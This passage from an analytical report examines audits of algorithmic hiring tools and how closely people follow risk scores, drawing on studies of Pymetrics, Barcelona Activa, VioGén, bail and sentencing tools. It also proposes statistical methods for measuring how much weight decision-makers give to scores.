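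Even the existing categories may lose their federal basis. New York's law takes them from the EEO-1 report, a yearly count of staff by race and sex that large employers file with the federal government. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that report. If it does, the city's law will refer to a federal requirement that no longer exists, so the city would be wise to write its own list of categories.

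### Rejection by many employers at once

An audit of one employer can't show whether the people it rejects are also rejected everywhere else they apply. Bommasani and colleagues could check because Pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID across all its clients. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any. If the decisions had been independent and each position had the average rejection rate of about 42%, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, which is only about 20 people, but independent decisions would have rejected almost nobody from all ten.

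The way the tool worked makes such repetition likely. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so the results of one bad session carried over from one employer to the next. The researchers also found 42 models that served more than one company.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which another team had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as they would have been if the employers had decided independently. The researchers conclude that relying on a single vendor links employers' decisions about an applicant in a way that ordinary hiring does not.

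The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the fictitious applicants had CVs designed to be equally appealing, while some real applicants are weaker than others and would do badly with any set of employers. Without a measure of applicants' ability, nobody can tell how much of the repetition came from the shared vendor. In a simulation in the same study, Pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But an applicant who doesn't know which jobs those are might have to apply widely. The researchers estimate that it would take 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

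Only the vendor has the data to measure how a system affects people, so a law that puts duties only on employers, like New York's, will never produce that measurement.

### The steps before and after the score

Small disadvantages compound over a hiring process. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but their overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold. An auditor who examines only the software sees one of the three stages and would miss the overall disparity.

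Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined the whole process that Barcelona Activa, a city agency, uses to find candidates for local employers. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the employer's wishes into keywords and filters, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and draws up a shortlist. The employer then interviews and decides. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

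Galdón-Clavell first compared the agency's candidates with the city's workforce to see who was missing before selection began. She then calculated the ratio of selection rates between groups as candidates moved through the process, tested whether the gaps were significant, and repeated the analysis within salary bands, sectors, contract types and age groups.

Overall, the process looked fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists for different kinds of vacancy were less even:

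| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for better jobs. The process also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries averaging €1,147 a year less than men's, and women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. The shortlisting rate was 10.3% for Spanish candidates and 5.8% for those from elsewhere in the EU, though the data did not cover language skills. The process shortlisted only 3.5% of the 285 candidates who identified as non-binary or other, and none of them reached an employer.

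The comparison with the city's workforce showed that the data contained no one aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the workforce. Galdón-Clavell can't say whether the agency never registered them, whether searches excluded them or whether someone removed them while preparing the data. A selection rate could not have revealed this gap, because it can't be calculated for a group with no applicants.

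The audit is better at finding disparities than at explaining them. The agency kept no record of the keywords its analysts typed or the filters they applied, which could include sex and age. The vendor did not disclose how it ranked candidates, and the data contained nothing about their experience or skills. The gap in full-time work could reflect women's preferences, since analysts may have been following what candidates had put in their profiles about the hours they wanted. Galdón-Clavell goes too far when she rules this out on the grounds that analysts, not candidates, chose the matches. In her discussion of limitations, she says more carefully that the data can't separate the effects of the candidates, the platform and the analysts.

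She also claims that an audit of the kind New York requires would have declared this system non-discriminatory. Strictly, New York's auditors don't have to declare whether a system discriminates, and they would have reported results by race as well as sex. But they wouldn't have divided the results by salary or contract, so they would have missed most of what she found. The gap between men and women also changed over the five years, so a single audit could have missed that gap too.

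### Would a fixed list of measurements invite gaming?

One objection to writing any measurement into law is that companies will optimise for it. A vendor that must show an impact ratio of 0.8 can pick the data, time period or model version that produces that figure. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on this practice, known as "discrimination-hacking", and Gerchick and Akselrod warn that a poorly designed audit can help legitimise a discriminatory tool. Galdón-Clavell concludes that regulators should not prescribe fixed procedures. She would have each organisation choose methods and benchmarks that suit its situation, and justify the choice.

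The danger is real, but the record in New York suggests that giving companies more choice makes it worse. The odd results there came from choices the rule left open, such as which test data to use and how to combine employers' data. If every company could also choose its own measurements, those with something to hide would choose measurements that hid it, and nobody could compare one tool with another.

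A company can also game a single figure much more easily than several. Moving the cut-off may improve the ratio at that point, but it won't help if the auditor publishes results for the whole range of scores. Merging jobs won't help if the auditor also publishes results for each job. Galdón-Clavell is right that no standard list would have included the salary bands that mattered in Barcelona, which is a good reason to let auditors add items to the list, but not to let companies remove them.

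### The minimum an audit should report

- The name and version of the tool, the job it screened for, the employer, and the dates the data cover. Without these, an applicant can't tell whether the audit has anything to do with the tool that scored her.
- The number of people in each group who applied and who passed, at every stage from application to hiring. Readers can then check the ratios for themselves, and small losses at several stages become visible.
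- Results for each job as well as the pooled result, because gaps in different jobs can cancel out.
- Selection rates at the cut-off the employer really uses and at other points in the range of scores. Equal numbers above the median can conceal a large gap among the top 20.
- A significance test for each gap, and the smallest gap the sample could have revealed. Otherwise readers will mistake luck for bias, or a tiny sample for a clean result.
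- How many applicants were of unknown race or sex, how many of them passed, and the range of ratios this allows. In many published audits the missing people could change the result.
- Where the data came from, how much of it came from this employer, and how the auditor produced any test data. Random numbers contain no evidence about a tool.
- Evidence that the score predicts performance in the job, with error rates for each group where the employer has the records to calculate them. A useless test can have a perfect impact ratio.
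- Results by age, and a description of how the tool works for people with disabilities, since the law protects them too.
- A comparison of the applicants with the local workforce, because selection rates leave out people who never got as far as applying.
- How much the people making the decision relied on the score. The same biased score does far more damage at the sorting chain than at the reading chain.
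- From vendors, the share of people who applied to several clients and failed at all of them, because no employer can see this in its own records.

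## How closely do people follow the scores they are given?

Spanish police officers keep about 95% of the risk scores a computer gives to victims of domestic violence. In one large American city, bail judges rejected more than half of the computer's recommendations to keep a defendant in jail. Both groups had the final say. How much harm a biased score does depends partly on how often an employer's recruiters or an agency's officials follow the scores they are given.

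### Officials who rarely change a score

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The program adds up weighted points and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection she gets.

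*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that officers left the risk level VioGén assigned unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas carried out the audit without access to the system's data, and the figure comes from a 2014 study, but Spanish officials gave roughly the same figure in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024). It may not describe current practice, because the government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025 (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, The New York Times, 2025).

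The figure is not enough to support Eticas's inference that officers are delegating their judgement to the system. Officers may raise a level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a level is too high has to leave it unchanged and is recorded as agreeing. Officers also use their judgement before the system assigns a level, for example when they decide whether a man has shown signs of extreme jealousy.

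An officer who treats a "low" rating as "safe" will still miss many of the women who are later killed. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. Those two levels covered a larger share of active cases in 2021, about 87%, so the scores do seem to contain some information about danger.

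Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since about 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Staff can disagree with it, but their evaluation matches the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, calls it the centrepiece of the process that leads to a parole petition and says it tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If he is right, and officials would be stricter without it, their agreement with it probably means that some prisoners get parole because of it.

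Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles between 2014 and 2019. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, a program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined what help the person could apply for. The rules made profiles difficult to change, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

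Trust does not explain why Polish officials followed the profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Similarly, an employer could show that its recruiters distrust a score without showing that they are free to ignore it.

### Judges who often depart from a score

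American courts provide the best field evidence on overrides, because they keep records of the score, the recommendation and the decision. In June 2011, a Kentucky law began recommending that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring bail money. If judges had always complied, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

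The law had a much larger effect on money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants for whom judges required no money bail rose by half. The two results are compatible because many defendants who have to post money pay it and go home. Even after this increase, judges were probably rejecting the new recommendation about as often as they accepted it, since they had required no money in only 32% of all cases before the law.

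Virginia's courts have used a risk score in sentencing people for drug, theft and fraud offences since July 2002. The state set a cut-off to identify the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders, and recommends an alternative to jail or prison for those below it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one, and judges seemed to use the score less as time went on.

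In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain, 12% of recommendations to release, and 18% overall. Yet the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, so the tool evidently had a strong influence on the judges even though they often rejected its advice.

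Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the overrides improved on the algorithm's decisions. For each judge, they estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the same share of people. The algorithm did better than 90% of the judges and worse than the other 10%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

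Bail is unusually well suited to this test because the law gives judges one narrow aim that researchers can measure. Recruiters have several aims, some of which never appear in the employer's data. Still, the pattern in hiring looks similar. In a study of 15 service-sector firms, managers who made more exceptions to job test results hired worse workers on average. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, cites this finding but cautions that it doesn't show that less discretion is always better.

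Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made better use of their discretion. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, and a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the families that could make a wrong score look odd, whereas a recruiter who sees only a ranked list has no such information about the candidates.

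### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI in hiring said they didn't reject applicants without human review. The university's researchers wanted to know whether this review would correct a biased recommendation.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was a decoy who lacked the qualifications. Participants did this once without advice and three times with recommendations they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set the recommendations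 themselves, basing the level of bias they called "moderate" on what they had measured in three real language models.

For well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, the results were:

| What the AI recommended | Estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Usually white candidates (moderate bias) | 75% |
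| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Usually non-white candidates (moderate bias) | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates at almost exactly the same rate as it did. Having a low opinion of the AI did little to reduce its influence. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, the chance of choosing mostly white candidates for a well-paid job fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

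These figures probably overstate how far a recruiter would follow a score against her own judgement. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI to break the tie. The AI never recommended the decoy, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would catch a bad recommendation. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, although experience didn't noticeably change their choices. But the result is worrying for close calls, which are common when hundreds of people apply for a job. A recruiter who always rejects unqualified people could still reproduce the software's bias when choosing among qualified ones.

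Professional recruiters don't always defer to software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters at the job site Jobindex analyse the advertisement, assess the software's recommendations and add candidates from their own searches. It also describes an experiment in which recruiters trusted recommendations more when they came from a human expert than from an AI.

There is less evidence about current language models, which can give a recruiter a fluent written reason for each recommendation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, published in September, still had to propose the basic experiment, which would compare people working alone, people who see only the AI's prediction, and people who also see a rationale linked to evidence in the application. The effect of such rationales is hard to guess, because in the earlier research that Wilson and colleagues review, explanations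 reduced over-reliance on AI in some tasks but not in others.

### Automation bias and its causes

Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer shows this bias if they would have accepted the score even if it had been wrong. Following a score isn't always a sign of it. Most of the bail judges would have made fewer mistakes if they had followed the algorithm more often, and a reviewer who checks a file carefully and agrees with the score isn't biased.

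A heavy workload is the most obvious reason people defer to scores. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Spanish officers had more work and became more inclined to rely on VioGén's scores, according to research that Eticas cites. Other things also changed during the pandemic, so workload may not explain the shift. People with little time don't always defer. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided before hearings that lasted less than five minutes, and they still overrode 18% of recommendations. When hurried reviewers override a score, they may be following a hunch that is worse.

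A more accurate tool can also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* recounts a study in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI than with a higher-quality one. With the better AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. The paper calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". Employers therefore can't treat a tool's accuracy as evidence that their recruiters will notice its remaining errors.

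Whether people see the evidence or the score first probably affects how closely they follow the score. The recruiter at the reading chain forms a view before she looks at the score, so she can notice when the two conflict. The recruiter at the sorting chain never forms a view of the 380 applicants whose applications she doesn't open. But seeing the evidence first can't be enough to make people independent, because Spanish officers question the woman before the program produces a score, and they still rarely change it. Isolating the effect of order would take an experiment in which some reviewers record a decision before they see any score.

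Rules about justifying a decision can push people towards a score or away from it. A Virginia judge has to give a written reason for a sentence outside the state's guidelines. When the risk score is low, the guidelines recommend an alternative to prison, but the ordinary prison sentence also counts as within them. A judge can therefore ignore the recommendation without writing anything, which may help explain why so many did. In Kentucky, judges did have to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a couple of words to a court officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

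Overriding the recommendation was so easy in Kentucky that the effort of justifying an override can't explain why the recommendation changed so many decisions. Albright thinks blame explains it. Kentucky's judges could already hear each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the law added a recommendation but left the calculation of risk unchanged. If judges cared only about the prediction, the recommendation should have made no difference.

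In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail if

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of a mistaken release

where the costs are damage to the judge's reputation. Suppose that demanding money gives a defendant a 50% chance of staying in jail, at a cost to the judge of 1. Without money bail, there is a 20% chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, at a cost of 4. Demanding money then costs the judge 0.5 on average and leniency costs 0.8, so he demands money. If an official recommendation to be lenient lets him share the blame, the cost of a mistaken release might fall to 2. Leniency now costs 0.4, and he changes his decision without changing his mind about the defendant. (The numbers are invented.)

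Some judges hadn't used the risk levels before the law, so they may have been responding to the prediction itself. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other cases, she concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cut-off. The reason for the effect is less certain than its size. Judges might also have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature and they thought they should.

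Evidence from Virginia supports the idea that scores protect judges from blame. The state introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet these offenders' sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Judges told them in interviews that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

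People can also be blamed for departing from a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) analyse this with a model in which a recommendation becomes the default and departing from it carries a penalty. For recruiters the penalty is lopsided, because a manager can ask why a recruiter ignored the software if she invites a low-scoring applicant who turns out badly, but nobody will find out if she rejects one who would have done well.

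### When people override scores for some groups and not others

Selective override means departing from scores more often for one group than for another. Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges had treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants.

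Virginia's judges were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring defendant who was white than with one who was Black. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score had widened racial gaps in sentencing statewide, but the gaps grew in the courts where the score influenced judges most.

People can also override scores selectively to protect a group. Virginia's score counts youth as a strong sign of risk, while judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of a prison or jail sentence would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It rose by only four because judges kept sparing young people with high scores. This leniency also helps explain why the tool didn't reduce reoffending, and the published version of the study still found no detectable gain in public safety (Stevenson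 and Doleac, 2024). Whether the judges used the tool badly depends on whether courts should punish young people less, which no measure of accuracy can settle.

Selective override can make an audit of the software misleading. Suppose the shop chain's software passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 1. The recruiter then reviews the rejected applications, a step meant to make the process fairer, and advances ten men and no women. Now 60 men and 50 women go forward, and the ratio is 0.83. An audit of the software alone would miss this disparity because it came entirely from the human review.

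### Does requiring a human reviewer protect anyone?

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to wrong outputs and override right ones. He concludes that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting a questionable tool by pointing to the person who has the final say, and when the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

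*El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study, also argues, based on VioGén and RisCanvi, that the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight is ineffective in practice. The record of these two systems is a reasonable warning, but it can't show how officials will behave under the new rules, because most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

The Allegheny County study is the best counterexample to Green's claim about what people can do. If the county had acted on the scores automatically, nobody could have rejected the wrong ones. The 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm also show that some reviewers can improve on an algorithm's decisions, although an agency would have to work out which ones.

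Others think that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* calls human review weak evidence of control unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for designing oversight that starts with a written description of the task, its risks and how much of the task the system automates. In its hiring example, an AI scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100, and the description says it "fully automates the applicant evaluation". An employer that had to write this down would find it harder to claim later that the score was only advice.

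Green and these critics disagree less than it seems. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval first. A new agency would need a trial to get that evidence about its own staff, so his proposal would slow down good tools as well as bad ones. But Green is right to put the burden on the agency, because the research gives no general answer that it could use instead.

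People in a single workplace may follow a tool closely for some decisions and not for others, so it isn't safe to presume that either the human or the machine decides. The same mid-Atlantic judges, using the same tool, followed 88% of its recommendations to release but only 46% of its recommendations to detain. A shop chain's recruiters might likewise question the software's low scores for a manager's job but never look at them for a cashier's.

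## How can an auditor measure the weight a score carries?

An auditor can measure reliance by changing the score on a file and seeing whether the decision changes. The rest of the file has to stay the same, because a strong applicant will tend to get both a high score and an interview, whether or not the recruiter looks at the score. Reliance is therefore a causal effect:

reliance = chance of advancing with a high score − chance of advancing with a low score

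where both chances are for the same file. Suppose the shop chain's recruiter would invite the woman with the 64 in 30% of cases, and would invite her in 70% of cases if the same application carried an 80. Reliance is then 40 percentage points for that file and that pair of scores. It would be zero if the recruiter ignored the score and 100 points if the score settled the matter. It also varies from file to file, since no score will help an applicant for a nursing job who isn't a nurse. An auditor therefore averages over many files and has to report which files and which scores she used.

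Nobody can observe both chances for one applicant, because a recruiter who has seen a file with a 64 can't then judge it with an 80 as if for the first time. Software is easier to test. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes giving people a right to rerun a tool with changed inputs, and notes that scores allow exact tests of this kind while human judgements rarely do. Rerunning the tool would show the applicant what produced her 64, but not how the recruiter used it.

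### Two employers with the same agreement rate

Suppose a bank and a hotel group use the same hiring tool. At each, the tool recommends 400 of 1,000 applicants, and staff advance 380 of those 400 and 20 of the other 600. The decision matches the recommendation in 380 + 580 = 960 cases, so the agreement rate is 96% at both.

Recruiters could produce the 96% figure with or without relying on the score. The bank's recruiters may have read every application and reached nearly the same conclusions as the tool because both were looking for relevant experience, while the hotel group's recruiters may have copied the score.

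An auditor can separate them with borderline files, the ones a sensible recruiter could decide either way. She gives each file a high or a low score at random and counts how many advance:

| | Advanced with a high score | Advanced with a low score | Gap | Margin of error, 100 files per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 55% | 50% | 5 points | ±14 points |
| Hotel group | 90% | 10% | 80 points | ±8 points |

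An "arm" is the set of files given one of the two scores. If only about 80 of the 1,000 applications were borderline, the bank's recruiters could agree with the tool on about half of those and still agree with it 96% of the time overall.

The margin of error comes from

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of files per arm. The bank's true gap could be anywhere from −9 to +19 points, so the auditor can't distinguish it from zero. The hotel group's lies between 72 and 88.

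Detecting a small effect takes far more files. For an 80% chance of finding a real gap, when the rates are near 50%, the number needed in each arm is about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ gap²

An auditor needs roughly 100 files per arm to detect a gap of 20 points, 390 for 10 points and 1,570 for 5 points. At five minutes a file, the test for a 5-point gap would take recruiters more than 260 hours. A test with 200 files can expose heavy reliance but can't prove that there is none. Such a test is probably good enough for laws that depend on whether a score "materially" influences decisions.

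These calculations treat every decision as independent. If only two recruiters read all 200 files, the result may not hold for their colleagues, so it is better to have many recruiters read a few files each.

### Withholding the score at random

The best evidence comes from real cases in which chance determines whether the decision-maker sees a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a tool recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return to court. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the last digit of the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors couldn't pick them.

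In the first year's 1,891 cases, Imai and colleagues found that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare the decisions with the tool's recommendations. Their published counts give these rates:

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
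|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Showing the judge the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, give or take about 4. An auditor who knew only that the judge agreed in 75.5% of cases when shown the score might have attributed all of that agreement to the score.

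The middle rows come closest to the definition of reliance. With the score hidden, cash bail was 28 points more common in the cases the tool considered riskier. With the score shown, the gap was 40 points, so the score accounts for about 12 points of it. The total use of cash bail hardly changed because the score made some decisions harsher and others more lenient. For the same reason, an employer can't prove that its recruiters ignore a score by showing that they invite as many people as before.

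Employers can run this kind of experiment too. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes one run with micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the paper's authors are affiliated. For four technical jobs, 1,108 applicants completed an interview with an AI. Some recruiters saw each applicant's CV and a keyword-based score, and others also saw a report on the AI interview. Of the applicants shortlisted without the report, 23% had been rated at least mid-level on every skill by the AI. With the report, the share was 25 percentage points higher, so recruiters clearly used it. But each recruiter worked under only one condition, so part of the difference may come from differences between the two groups of recruiters. Dane County's method, which varies from case to case whether the score is shown, avoids that problem.

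Random withholding has its own weaknesses. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores may learn to guess the missing ones, which would make the score's influence look smaller than it is. Staff may also find a hidden score elsewhere in the system, or never look at one that is available. In *Better Together?* (2025), a child-protection field experiment, researchers encouraged teams to check the algorithm and write down either its score or "No Score", which leaves a record of whether the team looked. The biggest practical obstacle is time, because collecting enough decisions takes months of cooperation from the employer.

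### Test files with altered scores

The borderline-file test at the bank and the hotel group is quicker. The auditor takes old applications, changes the identifying details, and has a test version of the software display whichever score she has drawn. Nobody's job depends on the outcome, so she can show recruiters a false score, which she couldn't fairly do with a live application.

The scores have to be believable. A 90 on an application that lacks a required qualification will give the test away, or will instead test whether recruiters notice gross mistakes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, suggests testing for this deliberately through "mystery shopping", in which the organisation plants misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers catch them. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's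 Office (ICO), lists the same exercise as an option in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit. Mystery shopping tests attention well, but it is a poor measure of reliance because a recruiter could catch every absurd score and still follow the software in every close case.

Results from borderline files also exaggerate how much the score matters overall, because those decisions are the easiest to change. An auditor should estimate what share of ordinary applications are borderline and report it next to the gap.

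A software fault can let an auditor measure how much a score influences decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a child-welfare study in Allegheny County, was possible because the tool had shown staff wrong scores without their knowledge. A bug fix or a new model creates a similar opportunity, but only if someone has kept both the score recruiters saw and the one they should have seen.

### The jump at a cut-off

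An auditor who can't run an experiment may still learn something from old records. The shop chain's cut-off is 70. Suppose 45% of applicants with a 70 or 71 advance, but only 20% of those with a 68 or 69. Applicants with such close scores are nearly alike, so most of the 25-percentage-point difference must come from which side of the cut-off they fall on. The Virginia sentencing results and the bail results from the mid-Atlantic city came from comparisons like this.

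Statisticians call the method regression discontinuity. In its usual form, crossing the cutoff determines what happens to a person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes a "fuzzy" version for scores that only inform a human decision, where crossing the cutoff changes the chance of an outcome. The size of that change measures the weight the score carries. The same paper warns that researchers may need extra data collection to obtain historical scores. If the software overwrites a score when the vendor updates the model, the auditor cannot make the comparison.

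The jump describes only people near the line, and it can be misleading even there. If the system automatically emails a rejection to everyone below 70, the jump reflects that rule and not the recruiters' judgement. If staff can raise a favoured applicant's score from 69 to 70, applicants just above and just below the line are no longer alike.

The method can also miss reliance completely. If a recruiter works down a ranked list, treating a 71 a little better than a 70 and a 70 a little better than a 69, there is no jump at the official cut-off. At the sorting chain, the real cut-off is below the 20th applicant, whatever that applicant's score. Bommasani and colleagues report that Pymetrics showed some clients two categories and others three or five, so an auditor has to look for jumps at the lines recruiters see on their screens.

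### Judgements before and after the score

Another approach is to have the recruiter record a judgement, then show her the score and let her revise it. Psychologists summarise the revision as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (score − first rating)

If a reviewer first rates an application at 80, sees a score of 64 and settles on 72, the weight is (72 − 80) ÷ (64 − 80) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the score. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The measure is not very informative when the first rating is already close to the score. For example, someone who moves from 65 to 67 after seeing a 64 has a weight of −2. An auditor should leave such cases out and report how many there were.

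For yes-or-no decisions, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of cases in which a person switches to the tool's recommendation, out of all the cases in which she initially disagreed with it. Suppose the bank's recruiters initially disagreed with the tool about 42 of 1,000 applicants and changed their minds about 2, while the hotel group's recruiters disagreed about 200 of 1,000 and changed their minds about 160. Both end up with 40 disagreements and an agreement rate of 96%, but reliance is about 5% at the bank and 80% at the hotel group.

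The weakness is that asking for a first judgement makes the recruiter form one. Someone who normally copies the score now has to read the file, and may then stick to her first answer to look consistent. High reliance under these conditions is therefore convincing, but low reliance may only show what recruiters can do when they have to read the file. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an online experiment on predicting rearrest in which some participants made a prediction before they saw the AI's, and others saw it at once. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues think that conclusion needs another look, and similar accuracy wouldn't prove similar reliance anyway.

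As a cross-check, an auditor can have two people read the same files without scores. If they disagree with each other on 20% of files, one of them must also disagree with the tool on each of those files, so on average they can agree with it on at most 90% of all files. If recruiters who can see the scores agree with the tool on 96% of similar files, the scores must be changing at least 6% of decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions and that the institution document how often they agree. An organisation that follows this advice will already have half the data for this check.

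### Heavy reliance and poor judgement

Guo and colleagues distinguish between following a score too often and following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a recruiter and the tool disagree about 100 applicants, and the tool is right about 60 of them. Ideally, she would follow it in only those 60 cases and make 100 correct decisions. Instead, she follows it in 80 cases and makes only 60 correct decisions.

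Anyone who follows the tool 80 times must be wrong at least 20 times, so at her level of reliance she could make at most 80 correct decisions. She loses 20 correct decisions by relying on the tool too much, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and another 20 by relying on it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss (the term does not refer to race or sex here). They divide each loss by the number of extra correct decisions that perfect choices would give compared with always following the better adviser. Here that number is 100 − 60 = 40, so each loss is 0.5.

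An employer's response should depend on whether people follow an AI too often or follow it on the wrong questions. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. They followed it more than was ideal, but that hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

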